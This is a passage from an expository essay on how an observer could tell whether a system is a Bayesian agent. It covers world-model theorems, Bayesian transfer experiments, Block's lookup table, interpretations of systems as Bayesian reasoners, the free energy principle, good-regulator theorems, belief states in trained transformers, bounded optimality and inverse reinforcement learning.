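$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

Suppose $P$ is 0.7 and the agent can pursue goals with 101 subgoals. The estimate is within about 0.07 of the truth if the agent succeeds at least 90 per cent as often as the best possible agent, and within about 0.2 if it succeeds only 10 per cent as often. Even an agent that usually fails can therefore reveal an accurate model, provided its goals are long enough. The agent may still know little about rare events, since an error of 0.01 is large for an event with a probability of 0.001.

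Agents that care only about the next step, by contrast, need to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal agent of this kind need not reveal anything about the probabilities.

They also extracted models from trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The models' average error was still low, and it fell as the agents learned to pursue longer goals, at about the rate the theorem would suggest.

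*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose at random and to environments that they can't fully observe. For random agents, $\delta$ must be below 1/2. This is because a robot in the drawer example that tossed a coin to choose its first button could still do at least half as well as the best possible robot, but its choice would reveal nothing. Cifuentes also proves a version that requires the agent to succeed at far fewer goals.

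These results are stronger than an older theorem by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, often summarised as "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Richens and colleagues point out that the "model" in that theorem is just a deterministic policy, which could take the same action in every state. By that standard, a rock could be a model of its surroundings. Under the newer theorems, the policy must contain enough information to predict what would happen after each action.

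These theorems don't show where that information is or how the system uses it. Richens and colleagues say their theorem shows that the policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent plans with it. Richens and Everitt also don't say how an agent arrives at its policies. Both theorems recover a model of the actual environment, which the agent must know well enough to succeed. A system could have a model and still fail because it plans badly. Richens and colleagues offer a variant in which the agent's choices need only be nearly optimal by its own model. The observer can then recover that model, but must assume from the start that the agent has one.

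### Bayesian transfer

Besides having an accurate world model, a Bayesian agent must combine its prior with new evidence, and combine the result with its utilities. Psychologists can test this by training people on some combinations of prior, evidence and payoff, then seeing how they respond to a new combination before they have had time to learn it by trial and error.

Laurence Maloney and Pascal Mamassian proposed this test, which they called "transfer", in *Bayesian decision theory as a model of human visual perception* (2009). Many experiments had found that people's perceptual judgements were close to the Bayesian ideal. Maloney and Mamassian argued that this was weak evidence of Bayesian calculation, because a process with little resemblance to it could also learn to perform almost perfectly on a familiar task.

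Suppose people have to guess the position of a hidden target on a screen. They know from experience where targets tend to appear, and on each trial they also see a noisy cue. If both the targets and the noise follow bell curves, the best guess is a weighted average of the usual position and the cue. The weight on the cue is

$$w=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{target}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{target}}+\sigma^2_{\text{cue}}},$$

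where each $\sigma^2$ is a variance, a measure of spread. The cue deserves more weight when targets are widely scattered and less when the cue is noisy.

| Stage | Variance of the targets | Variance of the cue | Best weight on the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Training | 9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Training | 1 | 3 | 0.25 |
| Test | 9 | 3 | 0.75 |

People who have learned the two variances separately can immediately work out the weight for the new condition, but people who have only learned a weight for each training condition have none for it. If they averaged the weights from the two training conditions that share a feature with the new one, they would get about 0.58. Experimenters must withhold feedback in the test stage, or measure the first few responses, because anyone could eventually learn the weight of 0.75 with practice.

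Changing the payoffs tests a different part of the calculation. Maloney and Mamassian pointed to experiments in which people touched a small target on a screen as quickly as they could. When the experimenters added a nearby area that cost money to hit, people moved their aim away from it by roughly the best amount given how inaccurate they were, with little sign of gradual learning.

Later results were mixed. Sato and Kording (2014), in *How much to trust the senses*, found that people who had learned how reliable a visual cue was could use that knowledge with a new prior. Kiryakova and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian transfer in a complex spatial localization task*, taught people two priors and then introduced a noisier cue. At first, people did not give the noisier cue significantly less weight than a more reliable one. In another experiment, people who had been told how much the two priors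 varied did give it significantly less weight, but their weights were still far from ideal.

This pattern fits a planner with limited computation better than it fits an exact Bayesian agent or a store of learned responses. A definition that includes people should therefore measure how much of the predicted change occurs rather than require all of it. The test has an advantage over the classical methods based on preferences because the experimenter controls the prior, the noise and the payoffs. But needing that control limits the test to systems that an experimenter can train and reward.

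### The four systems after a change

The rock fails every test of this kind. The thermostat fails when someone connects it to an air conditioner, and Miehling and colleagues exclude it for the same reason. But a thermostat could pass with just one more rule, to reverse its switch whenever the temperature moved the wrong way. Passing a test with a single change to the world is therefore weak evidence of agency, and the range of changes matters more than whether the system adapts at all.

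The planner's result depends on whether it can find out about the change. If the rules of chess changed so that stalemate counted as a win, a human player could adapt as soon as someone explained the new rule. A chess program with the old rules built in would keep avoiding stalemate when it was ahead. A program that took the rules as an input could adapt, even if it still blundered. Kenton and colleagues' assumption of optimal choice would exclude both the human and this program, but replacing it with a limit on regret could include them.

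A lookup table that copies a planner's moves in ordinary chess fails when the rules change, because it has no entries for the new game. But its maker could add the planner's moves for the new rules, and for any other rules an experimenter might try. Any finite test contains finitely many situations, so a large enough table can pass it. A table could also pass a test of Bayesian transfer if it contained the right weight for the untrained combination.

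Testing many combinations makes the lookup table a system would need much larger. A system that can combine what it learns has to learn only 30 things to handle ten priors, ten levels of noise and ten sets of payoffs, while a table needs separate responses for all 1,000 combinations. If the experimenter chooses the test combinations at random after training, a system that passes without room for that many responses is unlikely to be relying on a table. To use this argument, the observer has to know how much the system can store, which can't be determined from its behaviour alone.

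## Reading beliefs from a system's internal states

An observer can exclude a lookup table that passes every behavioural test only by examining how it produces its outputs. The observer also needs a rule for deciding which internal states count as beliefs and goals.

### A machine that only looks up its answers

Block argues in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that two systems could behave identically in every possible situation although only one of them is intelligent. He imagines programmers who list every conversation that people could type in an hour in which one party's replies are all sensible. They base those replies on what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a judge types a sentence, the machine searches the list for conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After each further remark from the judge, it searches again for conversations that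 begin with the whole exchange so far.

The machine can talk sensibly about anything, but Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster". The programmers thought of all its jokes in advance. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Block accepts that Martians with minds very different from ours could be intelligent. He excludes one way of producing behaviour, but admits he can't say exactly what the machine lacks.

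The list would be impossibly long. Block considers an estimate of 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful 20-word sentences, which would make 10<sup>1500</sup> conversations of 100 sentences. He replies that a definition of intelligence is a claim about a concept, so a merely conceivable machine can refute it. That reply is fair when the aim is to define a concept, but an observer who wants a practical test can ignore machines that will never exist.

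One could therefore amend the definition to require sensible replies without exponential growth in resources. Block objects that anyone who makes this change already accepts that internal workings matter, and that human brains may only postpone such growth. He also imagines a computer that holds a conversation by simulating every particle in a person's body. Its computation needn't grow exponentially, yet he thinks it isn't intelligent either. This example is less convincing than the table, because the simulated brain would go through the same steps of reasoning as a real one.

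### Whether agent-like behaviour requires agent-like structure

If huge tables can't exist, perhaps anything that behaves enough like an agent must also be built like one. *Agent structure problem* calls this a "pre-formal conjecture" and traces its recent history to a 2019 post by Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in the theory of agents. Garrabrant suggests that filling in a lookup table with the right entries may itself require an agent. His version of the conjecture therefore allows the agent-like structure to be in the program, in its causal history, or in whatever process brought it to the observer's attention. This version would treat a table and its maker together, much as Kenton and colleagues treat a thermostat and its designer.

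Alex Altair tried to state the problem precisely in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024). His working idea of agent-like structure has three parts: a world model that learns from observations, a planning module that predicts the results of possible actions, and a representation of values that selects among those results. He imagines running many policies in many environments for $t$ turns. We keep the policies that come within $\delta$ of ideal performance and have descriptions of at most $n$ bits. A theorem would then guarantee that every remaining policy $\pi$ satisfies

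$$\mathrm{struct}(\pi)\ge 1-\epsilon(t,\delta,n),$$

where $\mathrm{struct}$ runs from 0 for a lookup table to 1 for an ideal agent. Ideally, $\epsilon$ would shrink to zero as the policies ran for longer and performed better.

The limit on length excludes the tables. A table needs a row for every sequence of observations, and if each observation is a 0 or a 1, that means about 10<sup>30</sup> rows for the hundredth turn alone. Adding environments for which a table has no rows also excludes it. The environments also have to vary enough to make planning worthwhile. If they are all mazes without loops, keeping to the left-hand wall always succeeds without a model or a plan.

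Altair says this isn't yet even a conjecture, because most of its terms are undefined. The most important missing definition is that of $\mathrm{struct}$, which an observer would need to recognise an agent by its internals. A limit on length also allows compact rules of thumb that perform well without planning. Altair would consider a proof that such policies exist just as interesting as a proof that they don't.

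### Reading a counter as a Bayesian reasoner

A more exact proposal covers the beliefs and leaves the planning aside. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, consider a machine that changes its internal state when it receives an input. An observer proposes a model $\phi(s\mid h)$, which gives the probability of each input $s$ under each hypothesis $h$, and an interpretation map $\psi$, which assigns a belief $\psi(h\mid y)$ to each internal state $y$. The interpretation is consistent if, whenever input $s$ can take the machine from state $y$ to state $y'$,

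$$\psi(h\mid y)\,\phi(s\mid h)=\psi_S(s\mid y)\,\psi(h\mid y'),\qquad \psi_S(s\mid y)=\sum_{h}\psi(h\mid y)\,\phi(s\mid h).$$

This is Bayes' rule, with the belief assigned to the old state as the prior and the belief assigned to the new state as the posterior. The rule must hold for every physical change in the machine's state.

One of their examples is a counter that goes up by one after one kind of input and down by one after another. Let the inputs be wet and dry days. Suppose there are two hypotheses, that the town is wet and has rain on 75 per cent of days, or that it is dry and has rain on 25 per cent. Each wet day then multiplies the odds of a wet town by 3 and each dry day divides them by 3, so if a reading of 0 means even odds, a reading of $k$ means a probability of

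$$\frac{3^k}{1+3^k}.$$

At a reading of 1, the belief is 0.75. After another wet day, Bayes' rule gives (0.75 × 0.75) / (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25) = 0.9. The formula gives the same value for a reading of 2.

The newcomer with the umbrella has different beliefs, with a prior of 0.3 and chances of rain of 80 and 20 per cent. The same counter fits those beliefs equally well:

| Reading of the counter | Belief in a wet town, first interpretation | Belief in a wet town, newcomer's beliefs |
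|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.87 |

The observer can choose any starting odds and any strength of evidence, as long as a dry day exactly cancels a wet one. Nothing inside the counter favours one column over the other. Virgo and colleagues suggest that only something outside the counter could, such as what its designer intended or what evolution selected it for.

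A machine that keeps separate counts of wet and dry days has even more interpretations. We can interpret it as estimating a chance of rain that could have any value, or as being certain that the chance is either 75 or 25 per cent. The second interpretation is possible because it needs only the difference between the two counts, which is what the simpler counter records.

### How little consistency excludes

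The consistency condition does not depend on the real environment, so the beliefs may be false. This is reasonable, because an agent in unfamiliar surroundings can reason correctly from a mistaken model. But it also means that every machine, including a rock with a single internal state, satisfies the condition under at least one trivial interpretation, in which there is nothing to learn and the belief never changes.

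A thermostat meets the condition under a more interesting interpretation. Suppose it has one state after a cold reading and another after a warm one. The observer can interpret the first as certainty that the room is permanently cold and the second as certainty that it is permanently warm. A system certain that the room is permanently cold gives a warm reading zero probability, so if one occurs, Bayes' rule doesn't determine a posterior and the condition permits any belief. Virgo and colleagues recognise this gap and suggest stricter versions of the condition that might close it.

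The lookup table also passes if its internal state records the whole history. The observer can choose any prior and model, work out the posterior after each history, and assign it to the corresponding state. This interpretation is consistent, even though the observer does all the calculation.

The condition does exclude some interpretations of noisy machines. Suppose that any input could take a machine from any state to any other. After an input to which the machine's current belief gives a nonzero probability, every state it might enter must carry the same posterior, so all of its states must carry the same belief. A counter with a one in a trillion chance of jumping to any other reading would therefore have no informative interpretation, since the condition depends only on which changes are possible and not on how likely they are.

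As with unique optimality, an exact requirement only separates noisy systems from noiseless ones. Real planners are noisy and update only approximately. Virgo and colleagues expect similar conditions to exist for approximate inference, but someone would have to decide how much error to allow.

### Adding actions and goals

A system that only updates beliefs is a reasoner rather than an agent. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, extend the definition to machines with outputs. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which actions earn rewards and affect a hidden state that the agent can't see directly. The machine counts as an agent under an interpretation if its attributed beliefs are consistent and its output $\omega(m)$ in every internal state $m$ is the best action for the belief attached to that state:

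$$\omega(m)=\pi^*(\psi(m)).$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy for the decision problem. The machine never needs to receive the rewards, which exist only in the interpretation.

The earlier device that takes an umbrella when there have been more wet days than dry ones satisfies this definition because its choices match the newcomer's. Its outputs also narrow down the possible interpretations. With the newcomer's utilities and chances of rain, the belief at a reading of 0 must lie between 0.2 and 0.5, or the device would switch at the wrong point.

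But if the observer may also choose the goal, every deterministic machine of this kind passes. The observer can define the hidden state as a copy of the machine's own internal state and interpret the machine as always certain of it. The observer also assumes that all inputs are equally likely and that each one changes the hidden state exactly as it changes the machine. The beliefs are then consistent. Finally, the observer attributes the trivial goal of producing exactly the outputs the machine produces. Those outputs are always optimal, because the machine's actions don't affect what happens next. Seeing every internal state therefore doesn't rule out trivial goals.

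### Whether any object implements any computation

Philosophers faced a similar problem when they asked what it takes for a physical object to run a program. In 1988, Hilary Putnam argued that an ordinary object such as a rock implements every finite automaton, an abstract machine that moves between a fixed number of states. Suppose the automaton alternates between states A and B. The rock's condition is slightly different every minute, so we can label its conditions in the first and third minutes A, and those in the second and fourth minutes B. Under these labels, the rock goes through the same sequence of states as the automaton. John Searle similarly suggested that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern of moving molecules in it must have the same structure as the program.

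David Chalmers replied in 1996 that a mapping of this kind covers only what happened. An object implements an automaton only if it would also have moved to the state the automaton's rules require had it been in a different state or received a different input. Labeling each minute of the rock's history does not establish that the rock meets this condition.

Chalmers also found that this requirement isn't enough. An object with a reliable clock and a dial with different settings would still implement any automaton without inputs. He therefore considered machines whose states have several components, like the cells of a computer's memory, and required each component to correspond to a separate part of the object. The parts must also affect one another as the program specifies.

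The consistency condition already meets Chalmers's demand about what would have happened, since it applies to every possible change of state, not just those that occur. But it still leaves us free to choose what the states are about. His requirement on components could help exclude the lookup table, which stores only its place in the list, if we required each hypothesis to have its own part. But this might also exclude the umbrella counter, which needs only one number because there are only two hypotheses.

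### The free energy principle

The most ambitious attempt to find beliefs in physical states is the free energy principle of the neuroscientist Karl Friston. Levine explains the idea behind it. An agent with limited computation may be unable to calculate the exact posterior, so it chooses the best approximation $q$ from a restricted set of beliefs. It scores each candidate by its variational free energy,

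$$F(q,x)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid x)\big)-\ln p(x).$$

The first term measures how far $q$ is from the exact posterior after observation $x$. The second is the agent's surprise, which is large if the agent considered the observation improbable. For the newcomer, rain had a probability of 0.38 and a surprise of about 0.97. If the newcomer kept assigning probability 0.3 to a wet town, the free energy would be about 1.19. Moving to the exact posterior of 0.63 reduces it to 0.97, the lowest possible value.

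Active inference applies the same idea to action. The agent has a goal distribution $g$, which gives high probability to the observations it wants, and it acts to make those observations likely. A creature whose $g$ is concentrated on a body temperature of 37°C finds cold surprising and puts on a coat. An agent that only wanted to avoid surprise might retreat to a dark, quiet room, so in the theory agents also value gaining information. Levine notes that $\ln g$ works as a utility function, and that a suitable $g$ can represent any bounded utility function over observations. Active inference therefore doesn't prevent an observer who may choose $g$ freely from attributing trivial goals to a system.

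Friston's broader claim about physics is roughly that if a system's internal states interact with the outside only through a boundary, and the whole arrangement settles into a stable statistical pattern, then the internal states look as if they encode beliefs about the outside. Virgo and colleagues describe one version, which constructs those beliefs by matching the average internal state with the average external state for each state of the boundary.

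Suppose that whenever a stone's surface is at 20°C, its interior averages 18°C and the air averages 22°C. An interior temperature of 18°C would then represent a belief that the air is at about 22°C. The correlation is real, but calling it a belief adds little.

In 2020, Manuel Baltieri, Christopher Buckley and Jelle Bruineberg applied active inference to the Watt governor, which keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. Two balls swing outwards as the engine speeds up, which closes the steam valve. Philosophers had often used the governor as an example of control without internal representations. Baltieri and his colleagues nevertheless wrote its equations as reducing prediction error under a model of the engine. They concluded that such models may be part of the observer's description rather than part of the device, and that a theory that fits almost any system may explain little about minds.

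Critics have also questioned whether the principle applies as widely as its supporters say. Miguel Aguilera and colleagues examined some of the simplest systems it could apply to and found that its assumptions held for only a narrow range of them. The assumptions ruled out the differences between sensing and acting that are typical of living things. A central step in the argument also equated the change in a system's average state with the average of its changes, but the two are not equal in general.

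Friston and his colleagues have revised the assumptions over the years. Another difficulty is that the original theory derives a system's model from its actual environment, so the model can't be wrong. Biehl and Virgo report that Thomas Parr, in a comment on the paper by Aguilera and colleagues, allowed the model and the environment to differ. This allows agents to have false beliefs, but it also leaves the observer free to choose the model again.

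### What a good regulator has to believe

The idea that successful control requires a model is older than the free energy principle. According to *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026), Conant and Ashby proved in 1970 that the simplest optimal regulator must be a simplified copy, or homomorphic image, of the system it regulates. Their theorem assumes that the regulator knows the system perfectly, and it does not cover good regulators that are more complex than necessary.

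*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of the theorem that covers every good regulator, including those that can't fully observe their surroundings. It uses sets instead of probabilities, so a belief is the set of states that the environment might be in. After each input, the system rules out the states that don't fit that input. It may also forget information, so the new set can include states that the system could have ruled out, but it must include every state that is still possible.

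A simple thermostat illustrates the theorem. Its goal is to keep a room between 19°C and 25°C. The room warms by one degree per turn when the heater is on and cools by one degree when it is off. The thermostat turns the heater off at 22°C or above, turns it on at 20°C or below, and leaves it unchanged at 21°C. Once the thermostat is running normally, the heater is on only at 20°C or 21°C, and off only at 21°C or 22°C. We can take these pairs of temperatures as the thermostat's beliefs in its two states.

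Suppose the heater is on. The thermostat believes that the room is at 20°C or 21°C, so it expects 21°C or 22°C next. If its sensor reads 22°C or above, only 22°C remains possible. The thermostat switches the heater off, and its new belief, 21°C or 22°C, includes 22°C. If the sensor reads 21°C, the heater stays on, and the thermostat's belief again includes the true temperature. The same check works when the heater is off.

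In the general proof, an observer finds a set of combined states of the system and environment. Every state in the set satisfies the goal, and the system and environment never leave the set. The belief assigned to each internal state is the list of environment states that occur with it in this set. The list always contains the actual environment state and always implies that the goal is satisfied.

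The set isn't unique. The thermostat would also keep the room between 19°C and 25°C if the room started anywhere from 19°C to 24°C with the heater on, or from 20°C to 25°C with it off. With this larger set, the same thermostat has much vaguer beliefs. The observer also chooses the goal and which part of the world to treat as the agent.

Virgo and colleagues accept that their theorem applies to a doorstop, which has a single internal state and a single belief that never changes. They contrast it with a detective, who rules out suspects as the evidence comes in. They call the doorstop's model trivial, but don't offer a measure of how trivial a model is. One could measure how much the attributed beliefs vary with the internal state. That would exclude the doorstop and the rock and give the thermostat a low score, but it wouldn't exclude the lookup table, which can have as many states as the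 detective.

### Belief states in trained networks

Researchers who study neural networks have since looked for belief states directly. In 2024, Adam Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences of symbols from artificial processes with a few hidden states. An ideal predictor would keep a probability for each hidden state and update these probabilities after each symbol. With three hidden states, every possible belief is a point in a triangle, and for one of the processes the ideal predictor's beliefs form a fractal.

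The researchers looked for a linear map from the network's internal activations to the ideal beliefs. Such a map can only multiply the activations by fixed numbers and add up the results. The map they found reproduced the fractal. The activations also contained information about symbols further ahead, although the network was trained only to predict the next one.

A transformer processes the earlier symbols in parallel, whereas the usual Bayesian calculation takes them one at a time. In 2025, Mateusz Piotrowski and colleagues found that attention, the mechanism that combines information from different positions, carried out a constrained form of Bayesian updating suited to this parallel design. The network can therefore get close to the right belief without following the usual steps.

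Reading beliefs through a linear map gives much better evidence of Bayesian inference than a consistent interpretation alone. A linear map can do little of the inference itself, whereas Virgo and colleagues let the observer use any map, including one that does all of it. Researchers can also fit the linear map on some sequences and test it on others. A lookup table with arbitrarily numbered entries would probably fail this test, even if its predictions were perfect. The method also tolerates error, since the match only has to be close.

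But a successful map shows only that the information is present in a simple form, not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, researchers would have to change the activations so that the decoded belief changed, then check whether the predictions changed as Bayes' rule requires. They also need to know the ideal beliefs in advance, which is possible for an artificial process with three hidden states but not for ordinary text. Large language models may also work differently, as the tests by Falck and colleagues suggest.

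The theorems about world models have the opposite limitation. They show how to recover a model from an agent's behaviour, but not how to locate it inside the agent. Using both methods would give stronger evidence, because researchers could check whether the model recovered from behaviour matched the one decoded from the activations.

Even then, a network that only predicts symbols would be a reasoner without goals. To show that a network is a Bayesian agent, researchers would also have to find where it compares the values of its options and show that altering its decoded beliefs changes which option it chooses.

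## Counting agents with limited memory and computation

No real planner can carry out an exact Bayesian calculation. A world with only 100 yes-or-no features has about 10<sup>30</sup> possible states, and no computer could store a separate probability for each. A definition that requires exact calculation therefore excludes every real agent. Requiring only that a system do as well as its limits allow would count everything as an agent if the observer could choose those limits. Even a rock would qualify, because it does as well as possible for something that can only stay still.

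The ideal calculation is not always worth doing. Russell and Subramanian point out in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that a chess program that works out the perfect move may take 10<sup>50</sup> times too long, and would lose on time in a tournament. Ortega (2010), in *A Unified Framework for Resource-Bounded Autonomous Agents Interacting with Unknown Environments*, says the classical theory cannot explain how spiders build webs and bees find their way across complex terrain with very little computing power.

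### Satisficing and the cost of thinking

In the 1950s, the economist Herbert Simon proposed that real decision makers "satisfice", meaning they set an aspiration level and accept an option that reaches it. Suppose someone draws balls numbered 1 to 10 from an urn, putting each one back, and when they stop, wins as many pounds as the highest number drawn. A satisficer with an aspiration level of 8 stops at the first ball numbered 8 or more, after 3.3 draws on average.

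Any behaviour is good enough if the aspiration level is low enough, so the level needs a justification. The statistician I. J. Good offered one in 1971, when he defined "type II" rationality as maximising expected utility with the cost of deliberation included. If each draw costs 50p, someone holding a 7 should draw again, because one more draw adds 60p to the prize on average. With an 8, another draw adds only 30p on average, so the best aspiration level is 8.

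However, deciding when to stop thinking also takes thought. Russell and Subramanian object that choosing the best series of computations is often harder than the original decision. *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (Ortega and Braun, 2012) describes the resulting paradox that an agent with limited resources has to solve a more complex problem than an agent with unlimited ones.

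### The best program for a machine

Russell and Subramanian avoid the regress by comparing whole programs instead of single decisions. Let $M$ be a machine, $\mathcal L_M$ the set of programs it can run, and $\mathbf E$ a range of environments with a probability for each. A program is bounded-optimal if it has the highest expected utility $V$ of all the programs in the set:

$$l_{\text{opt}}=\arg\max_{l\in\mathcal L_M}V(l,M,\mathbf E).$$

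The program doesn't have to know that it is the best, or spend any time finding out.

In their small example, a machine can use three rules to choose an action. The quick rule takes 2 seconds and gives advice worth 0.2, the medium rule takes 5 seconds and gives advice worth 0.5, and the slow rule takes 7 seconds and gives advice worth 0.7. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next 10 seconds. At the deadline, the machine follows the best advice it has, and scores nothing if it has none.

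| Program | When each rule finishes | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Quick rule | 2 seconds | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 |
| Medium rule | 5 seconds | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| Slow rule | 7 seconds | 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 |
| Quick, then medium | 2 and 7 seconds | 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| Quick, then slow | 2 and 9 seconds | 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.21 |

No other sequence does better than 0.25, so the medium rule alone and the quick rule followed by the medium one are both bounded-optimal. On a machine twice as fast, the slow rule alone would be worth about 0.46 and the medium rule about 0.38. Whether a program is bounded-optimal therefore depends on the machine it runs on.

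A bounded-optimal program need not contain anything resembling Bayesian inference. A comment on *How We Picture Bayesian Agents* suggests that learning can gradually compile the Bayes-optimal solution into a very simple procedure, such as comparing a running total with a threshold. The umbrella counter from earlier would be an example.

Strict bounded optimality is still too demanding for a test. The number of different programs that fit in eight megabytes of memory has about 20 million digits. Russell and Subramanian don't know which of these programs plays chess best, and probably no existing program does. They also define a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets this standard if, on a machine faster by some constant factor, its worst results would be at least as good as any rival's worst results on the original machine, in all sufficiently complex environments.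 A planner that wastes half its time can still qualify. But the definition puts no upper limit on the factor, although Russell and Subramanian say that an enormous one would be unsatisfactory.

Anything can meet either standard if the observer may choose the machine. If $\mathcal L_M$ contains only one program, that program has the highest expected utility in the set for every environment and utility function. An observer can describe a rock as a machine that can run only "stay still", which makes the rock bounded-optimal both for winning at chess and for losing. Russell and Subramanian don't face this problem because they write for a designer who knows the machine and has chosen the goal.

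Psychologists have tried to find the limits by studying people. Lieder (2020) uses Russell and Subramanian's framework to redefine human rationality as thinking with the strategies that make the best use of the mind's limited time and computing power. On this view, someone whose estimate stays too close to an arbitrary starting number may have stopped adjusting it because more accuracy wasn't worth the effort.

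Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, turn the idea into a method. A researcher proposes which strategies the mind could use for a task and how much time and computation each would take, works out which is best, and compares its predictions with what people do. If the predictions fail, the researcher can revise the assumed limits and try again. This is a reasonable way to study creatures we already know to be agents. But a researcher who kept revising the limits without separate evidence for them, such as reaction times, could eventually make any behaviour look rational.

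### Trading utility against information

Ortega and Braun measure the cost of a decision by how far it takes the agent from its habits. Let $p_0(a)$ be the probability that the agent would take action $a$ without thinking, and $p(a)$ the probability after it has thought. The agent's choice probabilities maximise

$$F[p]=\sum_a p(a)\,U(a)-\frac1\beta\sum_a p(a)\ln\frac{p(a)}{p_0(a)}.$$

The first sum is expected utility. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new probabilities from the old, which is zero if the agent sticks to its habits. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) describes $\beta$ as setting the exchange rate between information and utility. A larger $\beta$ deducts less utility for the same amount of thinking.

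To find the maximum, define

$$p^*(a)=\frac{p_0(a)\,e^{\beta U(a)}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_a p_0(a)\,e^{\beta U(a)}.$$

Taking logarithms gives $U(a)=\frac1\beta\left[\ln\frac{p^*(a)}{p_0(a)}+\ln Z\right]$. If we substitute this into $F$, the terms in $p_0$ cancel and leave

$$F[p]=\frac1\beta\ln Z-\frac1\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p^*).$$

A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. For positive $\beta$, the unique best choice is therefore $p=p^*$, so $p(a)$ is proportional to $p_0(a)\,e^{\beta U(a)}$. If the habits give every action equal probability, this is the soft-optimal formula that MacDermott and colleagues use for a single decision.

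After a rainy first day, the newcomer expects a utility of 5 from taking the umbrella and about 4.2 from leaving it at home. If $\beta$ is 1 and the newcomer has no habit either way, the odds of taking the umbrella are $e^{0.8}$ to 1, or about 2.2 to 1, which is a probability of 0.69.

| Choice | Expected utility | Information cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a fair coin | 4.60 | 0 | 4.60 |
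| Take the umbrella with probability 0.69 | 4.75 | 0.07 | 4.68 |
| Always take it | 5.00 | 0.69 | 4.31 |

If $\beta$ rises to 5, the newcomer takes the umbrella 98 per cent of the time. Habit also matters, so someone who normally takes an umbrella one day in ten would take it with probability 0.2 when $\beta$ is 1.

An agent can obey this equation without solving it. In Ortega and Braun's account, the agent can't reason about its own limits and searches at random until its resources run out. *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2014) adds that, to an outside observer, the agent would appear to optimise the trade-off explicitly. This removes the regress, but it means the formula describes the agent's behaviour without showing what process inside the agent produces it.

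### Why dice now qualify

Under exact maximisation over all policies, a randomising system can't be uniquely optimal for any goal. Ortega and Braun's theory allows it to be. Take any choice probabilities $p(a)$ that are all above zero, choose any $p_0$ that is also above zero everywhere, and set

$$U(a)=\frac1\beta\ln\frac{p(a)}{p_0(a)}.$$

Then $p_0(a)\,e^{\beta U(a)}$ equals $p(a)$, so the theory predicts exactly these probabilities. A fair die fits the theory with equal habits and no preferences. Someone who takes an umbrella at random on 30 per cent of days fits with equal habits and a slight dislike of umbrellas.

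Reliable systems are now the hard ones to fit, because the formula gives nonzero probability to every action that the agent's habits allow, as long as $\beta$ and the utilities are finite. A rock that never moves fits exactly only if its habits rule out moving, and in that case every utility function fits it.

Ortega and Braun derive the formula from axioms about cost, but another derivation shows the circularity more clearly. *An axiomatic formalization of bounded rationality based on a utility-information equivalence* (2010) assumes that a free system is more likely to produce one outcome than another if and only if the first is more desirable. Anyone who accepts this can convert frequencies into desires, whether the system is a person or a die.

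The same freedom exists when actions have lasting effects. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, consider an agent that maximises its rewards plus a bonus for randomness. They assume that the observer knows the environment, the size $\lambda$ of the bonus, the discount factor $\gamma$ and the entire policy $\pi$. If the policy gives every action some probability in every state, the observer can pick any function $v$ of the state, and the reward

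$$f(s,a)=\lambda\ln\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}\mathcal T(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

makes the policy optimal. Here $\mathcal T(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ after action $a$. Setting $v$ to zero gives the trivial attribution, in which the agent likes each action according to how often it takes it. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the result to other smooth penalties, and *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this kind of analysis to continuous states and actions.

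Cao and colleagues also show how to reduce the freedom. An observer who sees optimal policies for the same reward in two sufficiently different environments can recover the reward, apart from a constant. Their formula implies that comparing two environments can also refute an attribution. With ten states and four actions, a reward that fits both policies has to satisfy 40 equations, and the observer has only 20 free numbers, so most pairs of policies fit no common reward. A die still passes this test, because it behaves the same way everywhere and fits a reward of zero in both environments.

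### Agents that do not know every consequence of their beliefs

The laws of probability also require a Bayesian agent to be certain of every logical truth. McGregor and colleagues give the example of someone who believes that a jar holds seven biscuits but doesn't believe that the square of the number of biscuits is 49. Their framework can't express this, because the two claims describe the same state of the world. They think an account of an agent's delays and errors would have to represent the difference.

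Leonard Savage raised the problem in 1967 with bets on a remote digit of π. To comply with his theory, a person would have to calculate the digit, even if the calculation cost more than the prize. That same year, the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed a weaker form of coherence, in which a possibility remains open for a person until they know it is false. Hacking's standard allows someone to think 1,001 is probably prime until they work out that it is 7 × 143. It excludes people who disregard what they have worked out, but it doesn't require anyone to work anything out, so a rock, which knows nothing, can't violate it.

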